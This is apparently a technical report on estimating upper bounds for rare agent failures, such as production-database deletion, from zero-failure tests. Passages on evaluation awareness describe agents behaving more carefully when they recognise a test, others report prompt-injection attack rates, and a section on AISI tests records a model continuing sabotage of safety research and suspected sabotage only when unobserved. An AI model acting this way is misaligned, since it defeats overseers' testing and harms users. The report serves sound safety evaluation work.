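Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assume that inputs arrive at a steady rate and that the software is equally likely to fail on each one. Software that just met the requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

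Even then, one failure would reveal little about the system's reliability. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a test that ends at the first failure and rarely rejects a good system would, more than half the time, accept a system ten times less reliable. Repairing the software after each failure and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

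In their calculation, the test is shorter when the system handles fewer inputs per mission and a tester can run them faster, which suits agents better than aircraft. For a system that receives one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, the expected time falls to 16 days. An agent's runs are slower, but the company can do many at once. If a run takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could complete three million runs in three weeks. Getting the tasks is harder than getting the computing, because a bound that holds under any clustering requires three million different tasks, drawn independently from the company's jobs.

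In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a Bayesian argument. They assumed that the failure rate is constant, that the test represents real use and that the observer has no prior beliefs about the rate. Under these assumptions, a system must run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of running another billion without one. The company's even odds of another 1,000 clean runs follow the same pattern.

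Prior knowledge can replace some of this testing, but only if it is already almost as strong as the conclusion. An observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have essentially believed in those odds before testing. A developer's good record gives only limited assurance. If ten earlier products built by the same method all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

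About two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test harness and the procedure that judges the outputs could be fully trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although other writers often attributed to them a limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

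Some researchers try to estimate very low rates without waiting for failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a language model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then correct the estimate for the adjustment. They tested this on two small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. But each estimate applies to one fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover the risk from prompts that nobody thought to test.

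### Miles without a fatal crash

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. It assumes that every mile carries the same chance of a death, independent of every other mile. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

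That figure is the best case, because it assumes no deaths during the test. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing any improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More frequent harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a test with no injuries would need only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and constant, although the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

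*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism applies to Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement without the 80% requirement, but not to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. An exact limit raises the 5 billion to about 6.4 billion. The number of deaths matters more than the choice of distribution. A fleet with ten deaths would need about 1.6 billion miles to bring the upper bound down to the human rate.

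Driverless fleets have since covered distances on this scale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The exact upper bound after three crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

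This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but the same mileage provides much less evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would have led to about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would therefore not quite fall below the human rate. Waymo also collected these miles in deployment, after judging by other methods that its software was ready for the road.

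The figures apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo partly avoids this problem by giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for the time of day.

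### When deployed runs differ from tested ones

The company can apply its test bound to deployment only if the deployed runs resemble the tested ones. This is the transport premise. If a share w of deployed runs is of a kind that the company never tested, the test says nothing about how often those runs fail. In the worst case they all do, so the bound for deployment is

(1 − w) × test bound + w

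| Share of untested runs (w) | Test bound of 0.30% | Test bound of 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% |

If 1% of runs in deployment are of a kind that wasn't tested, the bound rises from 0.30% to 1.3%. More runs of the tested kind can't bring it below 1%.

If it seems absurd to assume that every untested run fails, the company can make a milder assumption, such as that the failure rate of untested runs is at most ten times the bound for tested ones. With 1% of runs untested, the bound for deployment would then be only 0.33%. But the test provides no evidence for the factor of ten, so it has to come from knowledge of the agent and its work.

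The mix of tasks can also change in deployment even if none of the tasks are new. Suppose database clean-ups were one of the 40 test tasks and 2.5% of test runs, but are 10% of deployed runs. If no other task's share of runs grew by a larger factor, the average failure rate could be up to four times as high in deployment as in testing, so the bound for those 40 tasks rises from 0.30% to 1.2%.

Some changes affect only a few runs. If 5% of deployed jobs are longer than any in the test, the worst-case bound is 5.3%, unless the company can argue that later actions are no more dangerous than earlier ones. But a new tool can affect every run, even those that never use it, because its description is part of the text the model reads. If the company treats as untested only the runs that use the tool, it assumes that the description doesn't affect the others.

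Hostile users are harder to allow for. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, the formula gives 0.40%. Attackers choose their inputs to make the agent fail, so a failure rate near 100% is a realistic assumption for those runs. The share of runs that contain an attack, w, could also rise quickly, because an attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it and tell others.

After a model update, every run comes from a model the company never tested. If the provider replaces the model two months into a six-month deployment, and the number of runs per month stays the same, this affects two thirds of the runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a provider can also change a model without changing its name, in which case the company may not know that it is running an untested model.

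A change doesn't always have a large effect. When Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of failed answers rose from 5.5% to 7.6%, a factor of about 1.4. If the same factor applied to the company's agent, a bound of 0.30% would become 0.41%. But Broadwater measured fairly common failures in text answers, and the rate of deletions could change by a different factor.

Mechanical engineers often protect against unfamiliar conditions by testing under heavier loads than they expect in use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this works because a design that withstands heavy stress will also withstand milder stress, but software usually has no comparable measure of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events. An agent that passes 40 unusually difficult tasks could still delete a database during an easy one if the easy task involves two databases with similar names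 and none of the difficult tasks did.

### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If the agent is more careful when it recognizes a test, the bound may not hold for deployed runs, even those with the same instructions and tools as the tested ones.

Suppose the agent would have deleted data in some test runs, but recognizes a share r of those runs as tests and behaves safely in them. The test then records only a share 1 − r of the deletions that would have occurred in use, so the company has to divide its bound by 1 − r, as with a grader that misses deletions. For independent runs, the bound is 0.60% if r is 50% and 3.0% if r is 90%. If r is 100%, there is no useful bound.

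A single clue may also let the agent recognize many runs as tests. If every record in the test database has the same creation date, the agent could notice this in all 1,000 runs. More runs in the same test copy would not help, since the agent could recognize those too.

Zhao and colleagues include such cues among the features that make an agent's risk hard to estimate, and cite Needham and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models can tell a test from deployment. But the company cannot determine r from a measure of how well a model does this. A model might recognize nearly every test without changing its behavior, or recognize only the few in which it would otherwise have caused harm.

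Comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the cue would be more useful. Zhao and colleagues did something close to this when they announced a safety gate in the agent's prompt. Their predictions, based on earlier logs in which the prompt did not mention the gate, did not match the live runs. They conclude that results carry over only for cues that were present in testing. But their experiment concerned a gate rather than a test, and the harm they measured was much more frequent than the company's deletions, so it doesn't provide a correction factor for the 0.30% bound.

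The company can't easily measure the effect on deletions itself. Suppose it made 500 of its runs obvious tests and the other 500 as realistic as possible, and saw no deletions in either group. The two deletion rates could still differ. The realistic runs alone would give a bound of 0.60%. If the company doubts that the obvious tests represent real use, it should rely on that figure and make its future runs realistic.

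An agent's awareness that it is being tested can also make the bound too high. An agent that recognizes a test copy may delete data more freely because nothing real is at stake. If it still completes 1,000 runs without a deletion, it is probably safer in deployment than the bound suggests. But an agent that is more careful in tests can also produce an all-zero record, so the company can't tell from the record which kind it has.

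### Testing on real work

The most direct way to support the transport premise is to test the agent on a random sample of past jobs, such as last year's maintenance tickets. The company can also check a new model before an update by giving it the same jobs as the old one. But past jobs don't include requests for newer tools or attacks invented since then.

Restarting earlier runs from saved points can take fewer agent calls than testing live. Zhao and colleagues used this method on two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal, because a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable. They restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and ran the agent from there. For both gates, this led to the same decision as live tests. It took half as many agent calls as a live test designed for the purpose, provided that the log already existed.

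The predicted harm rates were within 1.5 percentage points of the live ones. That is accurate enough for gates under which the agent causes harm in more than a tenth of its runs, but not for a bound as low as the company's 0.30%, which is a fifth of that margin.

The restored situation also has to match the live one. Zhao and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two situations. If this difference is at most γ, the harm rate is wrong by at most γ times the share of runs that continue from a restored point. If every test run starts from a restored copy, the company has to add γ to its bound. A 1% mismatch then raises a bound of 0.30% to 1.3%, the same increase as when 1% of runs are untested.

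The company can use its deployment logs to estimate how much of the work is new. Suppose it draws 1,000 deployed runs at random and all are of kinds it had tested. If it allows a 2.5% chance of error for the untested share and another 2.5% for the test, each has a bound of 0.37%, and the combined bound is 0.74%. This assumes that the tested kinds occur in the same proportions as before. The bound also depends on how the company sorts runs into kinds, because two database clean-ups may look alike in the logs but differ in the detail that makes the agent choose the wrong database.

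Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before self-driving cars are widely used, because their safety may remain uncertain even with better test methods. A pilot largely avoids the assumption that failure rates in testing carry over to deployment, since its runs are real deployment, at least for the users and period it covers. It also exposes the company to the failure it is trying to measure. If the true failure rate were at the 0.30% upper bound, a pilot of 1,000 runs on the live systems would cause three deletions on average.

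## Bounds tighter than the run count allows

After 1,000 independent runs without a critical failure, the count alone can't support a 95% upper bound below about 0.30% (3/N, where N is the number of runs). To get a lower bound without more clean runs, a company has to add other information. It can split the failure into steps and test each step separately, or alter the agent so that it fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Either approach can give figures hundreds or thousands of times lower than 3/N, but the reduction depends on assumptions that the test doesn't check.

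### Splitting a failure into milestones

A dangerous outcome often takes several steps. To delete a production database, an agent might have to connect to the live database instead of the test copy, then send a destructive command. The probability of both steps is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If both are small, their product is much smaller than either.

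Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test for dangerous capabilities, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe and reanalyse that work. Phuong and colleagues divided a task into ordered milestones, prepared a starting state for each one, and ran the agent ten times from each state. A "success" in such a test means that the agent manages to do something dangerous, so a record without successes is reassuring. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported a bound below 1 in 2,700 on the probability of success in one complete trial, from the first milestone to the last.

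The bound is a 97.5% credible limit with a separate uniform prior for each milestone. After ten runs without a success, the posterior mean for each milestone is 1/12, and the product of the four means is 1 in 20,736. The limit is higher than that because the four rates are uncertain. But it is far lower than the product of the four separate 97.5% limits, which are 28% each and multiply to about 1 in 150, because all four rates are very unlikely to be that high at once.

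Forty complete trials without a success would have given a limit of 8.6% under the same kind of prior. The testers would have needed about 10,000 complete trials to reach 1 in 2,700 directly.

The company could do something similar with its 1,000 runs. Suppose it gives the agent ordinary tasks in 500 of them, and the agent never connects to the live database. In the other 500, it starts the agent already connected to the live database, and the agent never deletes anything. If all runs are independent and each rate is the same for every task, the chance of this result depends almost entirely on the sum of the connection rate and the deletion rate once connected. For a given sum, the product of the two rates is largest when they are equal, so the 95% upper bound on the product is 0.30% × 0.30%, or about 1 in 110,000. A direct test would need about 335,000 clean runs to reach the same bound.

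### Steps that share a cause

The multiplication is correct only if the second factor is the agent's chance of passing the second step after completing the first step on its own. Runs started from a prepared state may measure a different probability.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Suppose a hidden cause is present with probability r, and the agent succeeds at every step if it is present and at none if it is absent. In separate tests, two steps each succeed with probability r, so a tester who multiplies these probabilities gets r². But in a complete trial, an agent that passes the first step is certain to pass the second, because the hidden cause must be present. Both steps therefore succeed with probability r. If r is 5%, the tester's figure is 0.25%, one twentieth of the true probability.

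For a database deletion, such a cause could be an agent confusing the names of two databases. The agent will then both connect to the live database and delete tables there without hesitation, because it believes it is working on a copy. If the same confusion arises equally often in the runs from the prepared state, all 1,000 runs test for one hidden cause, and the bound returns to 0.30%.

The prepared state could also remove the cause of the failure. If the setup makes it obvious that the connection is live, none of the second 500 runs shows what a confused agent would do. The company then has to rely on the first 500, which give a bound of 0.60%, twice the bound it would have got from 1,000 ordinary runs.

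If nothing is assumed about how the steps depend on each other, the milestone runs can't give a tighter bound than the same number of complete runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for software that fails only when all of its components fail. Without any assumption about dependence, the bound from Phuong and colleagues' forty runs would be 8.8%. The entire reduction from 8.8% to 1 in 2,700 comes from assuming that success at one milestone doesn't make success at the next more likely than the prepared runs suggest.

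The task is another shared cause, since some tasks may make both steps likely while most make neither likely. Suppose the company splits the 25 runs of each of its 40 tasks about evenly between the two steps. In the worst case, all the risk comes from a single task on which the agent takes each step about 11% of the time. It would then complete both steps in 1.3% of that task's runs, so the bound on the average over these 40 tasks is 0.03%. This is a tenth of the ordinary bound, but about 36 times the figure from assuming equal rates across tasks. For a wider population of tasks, splitting the failure leaves the worst-case bound at 7.2%.

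The milestones also have to cover every route to the failure. The PocketOS agent deleted the data through a request to the hosting company, so a tester who had defined the first milestone as connecting to the live database would have missed that route.

Some evidence suggests that these problems matter in practice. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents succeed from start to finish. An agent may, for instance, reach a milestone in a state that suits its own plan better than the one the testers prepared. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety claim because they understate the risk.

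### One trial or many attempts

A bound on one complete trial doesn't apply to an agent that keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore use the same forty runs to ask how many attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt.

| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered |
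|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the first milestone | 185 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The difference comes from whether the agent needs its four successes in a row. If every milestone has the same success rate, the highest rate consistent with the record is 8.8%. If every failure resets progress, the agent must pass four milestones in succession, and its chance of doing so from any given start is about 1 in 16,600. It gets fewer than 185 starts in 185 attempts, because some attempts continue sequences that later fail. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. At a success rate of 8.8%, it has a 0.8% chance of getting them in 10 attempts and a 1.2% chance in 11.

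The 1 in 16,600 is a confidence bound, while Phuong and colleagues' higher figure of 1 in 2,700, from the same runs, is a credible limit. The credible limit assumes uniform priors, under which high success rates are quite plausible.

Whether a failed attempt resets the agent's progress matters even more when testers plan for a long campaign. To show that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of passing four milestones in a million attempts, they need about 1,200 clean runs if every failure resets progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

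A deployed agent may well keep some progress between runs. If one run saves the live database's password in a shared configuration file, every later run can start with it. The calculations also assume that the agent doesn't improve between attempts and that the attempts share no hidden cause. With a hidden cause like the one in the counterexample, the forty runs would not support a limit of 1% for even one trial, because their bound is 8.8%.

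### Making failures more common

Importance sampling uses an altered agent that fails often enough for testers to count its failures. The distribution of runs that this altered agent produces is the proposal distribution, or proposal for short. Each failing run then gets a weight, which is its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the proposal. For N runs drawn from the proposal, the estimated failure rate of the original agent is

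(sum of the weights of the failing runs) / N

Suppose the company's agent can delete data in two ways. It uses the wrong database name in 0.02% of runs and starts a clean-up script in the wrong folder in 0.08%, so its failure rate is 0.10%. The company doesn't know these figures, but it can calculate the weight of any run it observes. The table shows two possible proposals.

| Route to a deletion | Original agent | Even proposal | Weight | Uneven proposal | Weight |
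|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong database name | 0.02% | 5% | 0.004 | 25% | 0.0008 |
| Script in the wrong folder | 0.08% | 20% | 0.004 | 0.001% | 80 |

The even proposal makes both routes 250 times as likely. In 1,000 runs, the company would see about 250 deletions, each with a weight of 0.004. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.10%, the correct rate.

For a language model, the probability of a run is a product of token probabilities, so the company needs those probabilities from both the original and the altered version. A customer who can only send requests and read replies often can't get them. Responses from databases and other tools don't affect the weight if they depend only on what the agent has done, because they contribute the same factor to the run's probability under both versions.

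### When the proposal misses a route

Under the uneven proposal, wrong names are very common, but the script almost never runs in the wrong folder. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, the company would see about 250 deletions, all from wrong names. Their weights add up to 0.2, so the estimate is 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, the script runs in the wrong folder, usually once, and that run's weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 8%, 80 times the true rate.

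These estimates are still unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over many tests, but a company that runs one test will almost certainly get a figure that is much too low. If the proposal never runs the script in the wrong folder, the estimator is biased and gives about 0.02% however many runs the company makes.

The company could not detect the problem from the observed weights. In nearly every test they would all be identical, which looks like a sign of a precise estimate. Yang and colleagues, who estimate rare outputs by adjusting a model's weights, describe the same problem with the effective sample size, a common check on how evenly the importance weights are distributed, which can be high even when the sample is missing the routes that carry most of the risk.

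### What three recent methods achieved

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 rare events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the events, a particular token appeared in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but for most of them the researchers could calculate a precise reference probability from the original model's token probabilities and compare their estimates with it.

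For GPT-2 Small texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Each event required its own proposal, which took 38,400 sampled texts to train. Even including this training, the method used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling. With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

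The savings were much smaller for events that could happen in more ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method reduced the number of samples by at most a factor of 196 and the computing by at most a factor of 11. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.66%, it took about 146 times as much computing as direct sampling. A tenfold error is also too large for many release decisions. If a company's limit is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.02% with that much error can't show that the agent meets the limit.

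In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied failures closer to those a company might care about. They used versions of Qwen3-8B that further training had made less likely to write insecure code. Their method compares the token probabilities before and after that training, then shifts them in the opposite direction until failures are common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 altered runs failed, while 2,000 runs of the model before or after the training typically contain none.

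The method then extrapolates back to the original model's failure rate. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate changed roughly in a straight line with the strength of the alteration. The token probabilities of the failing runs give the slope of that line, so a single batch of 1,024 graded runs is enough to extend it back to the unaltered model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct sampling, some of which were below 0.01%. The method also needs an ungraded scan to determine how strongly to alter the model, and on short pieces of code this scan accounted for most of the sampling.

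Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same altered runs, and their results show how a missed route affects the estimate in practice. For longer pieces of code, they checked how many of the original model's failures had the same form as a failure in the altered runs. The table gives five of their twelve cases, with each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is a perfect result.

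| Measured failure rate | Failures whose form appeared in the altered runs | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first case, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate, because resampling the altered runs can't produce a kind of failure that none of them contains. In the second case, the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure appeared once and dominated it. Extrapolation avoided those two errors, but its estimate was about eight times too low in the third case and five times too high in the fourth.

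Importance sampling was more accurate when the altered runs contained nearly all forms of failure. But a tester can only find that out by collecting many failures from the original model, which the method is supposed to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because both estimates come from the same runs, and in the third case both were far too low.

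*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines rare-event sampling with splitting a failure into steps, using levels of severity rather than milestones in a task. Suppose the failure is an extremely long answer. The tester draws random prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers, and generates variations of those prompts, accepting only variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest in that tenth. Three such rounds reach answers so long that a random prompt would produce them only about 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). The tester needs only the model's replies, so the method also works on models whose token probabilities are not available.

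Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with published weights, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate a probability. This probability applies to artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary. They describe it as a controlled measure for comparing models, not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a graded scale of severity, such as how much too long an answer is. If an agent never touches the live database, any scale based on deleted data gives every run the same score.

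### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Yang et al. and Reichherzer et al. estimate how often a model fails on prompts the tester has already chosen. The company could use these methods to show that each of the 40 tasks has a very low failure rate, but this would not lower the worst-case bound of 7.2% for the wider population of tasks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between prompts. They study each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in response to it. Some prompts are much riskier than others, and a large deployment will include prompts riskier than any in the test. To forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set, the researchers look at the riskiest prompts in a test set and extrapolate from how prompts become rarer as the elicitation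 probability rises.

Suppose a tester measures the failure risk of 1,000 prompts and finds 100 with a risk above 0.001%, ten above 0.01% and one above 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in risk makes such prompts ten times rarer, so a log-log plot of the share of prompts above each risk level is a straight line. If the line continues, a deployment with 100,000 prompts should include about ten with a risk above 1% and one with a risk above 10%, although no prompt in the test came close to 10%.

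The tester has to measure risks as low as 0.001% for single prompts. If the failure is a specific piece of text, the tester can calculate its risk directly from the model's token probabilities, even if the text never appears. An agent can delete a database through many different sequences of actions, so measuring that risk would take a very large number of runs or one of the methods that make failures more common. Any error in those estimates would carry over into the forecast.

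The forecast also assumes that the line continues beyond the data. If a rare type of request makes the agent fail every time and the test set contains none, the riskiest prompts in the set won't reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues say the method could be improved by testing whether the assumed distribution fits, modeling whether the test set captures the extreme prompts, and estimating the uncertainty of the forecasts. They hope that past prompts will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when new prompts would show whether the line still holds. With only 40 tasks, the company would have to fit its line to a handful of points.

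### Which results are guarantees

A confidence bound comes with a limit on how often the procedure that produces it is wrong. Most rare-event methods have no such limit. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) criticize several earlier methods, including the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, for providing only empirical estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

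| Method | What it adds by assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound on independent runs | Nothing further | Guaranteed upper bound |
| Milestones, as in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | No other routes, and no step easier in use than in the prepared runs | Upper bound, guaranteed only under these assumptions |
| Milestones, as in Phuong and colleagues | Independent priors, and prepared runs that represent real ones | Credible limit |
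| Importance sampling | The altered runs contain every important route | Estimate |
| Extrapolation from an altered model | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing in a straight line | Estimate |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts | The pattern continues, and test prompts represent future ones | Estimate |

Importance sampling could give a guaranteed upper bound if the company could prove a minimum factor by which the proposal raises the probability of every failing run. If that factor were 250, the altered agent would fail at least 250 times as often as the original, so 1,000 altered runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.30%/250, or 0.0012%. With a proposal like the uneven one in the example, the guaranteed factor is only 1/80, so the bound is 0.30% × 80, or 24%.

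Such a proof is hard to obtain for an agent, because the factor multiplies over all the tokens in a run. If the company can only guarantee that each token is at least 99% as likely under the proposal as under the original, a failing run of 1,000 tokens might be only 0.004% as likely. A simple safeguard is to make half of the 1,000 runs with the original agent. If none of those 500 runs fails, they give a bound of 0.60%, whatever failures the proposal misses.

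Nazeri and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Their algorithm explores the possible answers token by token, starting with those that look most likely to be harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true probability is at least this sum, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. The bound holds with certainty, rather than with 95% confidence, as long as the grader labels the answers correctly and an answer that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues.

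A lower bound can show that an agent is not safe enough, but not that it is safe. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7 produced no harmful answers, so the exact interval started at zero. If a search of this kind found deletions with a total probability of 0.2% on one of the company's tasks, the company would know that the agent misses a 0.1% target on that task, even if all 25 runs had been clean.

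## How to report a zero count

Developers and evaluators often report that a serious failure never appeared in their tests, but they differ in how much they say about the remaining risk. Of six examples from 2026, two include a usable upper bound, one includes an upper bound of 0%, and three include no bound.

### Six published zeros

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. An attacker had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attempt succeeded.

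The same card includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research while helping with it and saw no sabotage in its main test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found none by four other models, including GPT-5. The remaining three examples are research papers. CLAWSBENCH, by Li and colleagues, tested office agents, NetInjectBench tested network agents, and CORE-RL tested agents that control simulated robots.

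| Result with no failures | Tasks | Runs of each | Upper bound | Method | Allowance for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: browser attacks with auto mode | 129 | 10 | None | None | Counts both attempts and scenarios |
| AISI, in Anthropic's card: research sabotage | Not given | Not given | None | None | None |
| Souly and colleagues: research sabotage | Not given | Not given | None | None | Separate counts for branches of a conversation |
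| Li and colleagues: unsafe office actions by Claude Opus 4.6 without guides | 24 | 5 | 0% | Task-level bootstrap | Yes, but the interval has zero width |
| NetInjectBench: unsafe network actions with a policy gate | 240 | 1 | 1.58% | Wilson interval | None |
| CORE-RL: breach of a safety limit | 1 set of conditions | 10,000 | 0.04% | Exact bound | New starting state for every run |

Anthropic gives no bound, but it publishes enough for readers to calculate one. Without the safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If every attempt had been independent with the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. The success rate and the number of scenarios with a success together imply an ICC between 0.35 and 0.85.

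If the 129 scenarios were a random sample and attacks clustered about as strongly with auto mode as without it, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be between 1.0% and 2.0%. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give 0.23%. Counting only scenarios gives 2.3%, which is an upper bound on the share of scenarios that the attacker could break within ten attempts.

In a computer-use test elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts as "not distinguishable from noise". The same caution applies to the browser test. With auto mode, the attacker broke one scenario against the older Opus 4.8, giving a scenario-level bound of 3.6%, so the test barely distinguishes the two models.

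News coverage can make a zero sound even stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the zero and the 129 scenarios, but a 2.3% bound falls far short of showing that the problem is solved. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can plant one instruction on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it.

AISI reported a zero count in its main test of Opus 5 but not the number of runs, so readers can't do a similar calculation. In a second test, AISI started the model partway through a run in which sabotage of the research had already begun, and the model actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. That gives an upper bound of 0.42% if the samples are independent.

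Souly and colleagues give no number of scenarios or runs either, and their zero also depends on human review. A model grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers checked some of these by hand and found only false alarms. They had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so it could have missed real sabotage.

Two of the four models often refused to help with the research. A run that ends in a refusal provides little evidence of what the agent would have done if it had accepted, so a report should give the number of runs in which the agent attempted the work. Souly and colleagues built each scenario by combining a research goal, a method and two other factors, so the scenarios also share components. Twenty scenarios with the same goal may provide much less evidence than twenty with different goals.

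The AISI researchers also warn that models can recognize these tests when asked, that the scenarios cover only part of the risk, and that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would notice. These warnings are useful with or without a bound, but readers still need the number of runs.

Among the research papers, CORE-RL has the best-supported bound, because the experimenters drew a new starting state for every run. NetInjectBench's 1.58% bound applies to a wider population only if its 240 scenarios are independent draws from that population. Li and colleagues disclose that they lost 36 of their 7,260 planned runs to infrastructure failures, which many readers would want to know.

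### What a report needs

The total number of attempts does not show how a test was designed. VentureBeat reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. If those were the only attempts and they were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. In Anthropic's later coding test of Opus 5, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If all 8,000 attempts failed, the upper bound would be 0.04% for those 40 scenarios and, under any clustering, 7.2% for a wider population of scenarios.

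Attack success also depends on the environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 78.6% of attacks on the same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded within 200 attempts.

The table below lists what the company's report should contain if the company drew its 40 tasks at random from last year's maintenance tickets.

| Item | Entry in the company's report |
|---|---|
| Critical failure | A run that deletes production data the task did not tell the agent to delete |
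| Date of the definition | 2 March, one week before the first run |
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools and time limit |
| Tasks | 40, drawn at random from last year's tickets |
| Runs per task | 25, or 1,000 in all |
| Exclusions | None; no run crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal |
| Detection sensitivity | The grader caught all 50 planted deletions, so at least 93% |
| Population claimed | These 40 tasks and, separately, all of last year's tickets |
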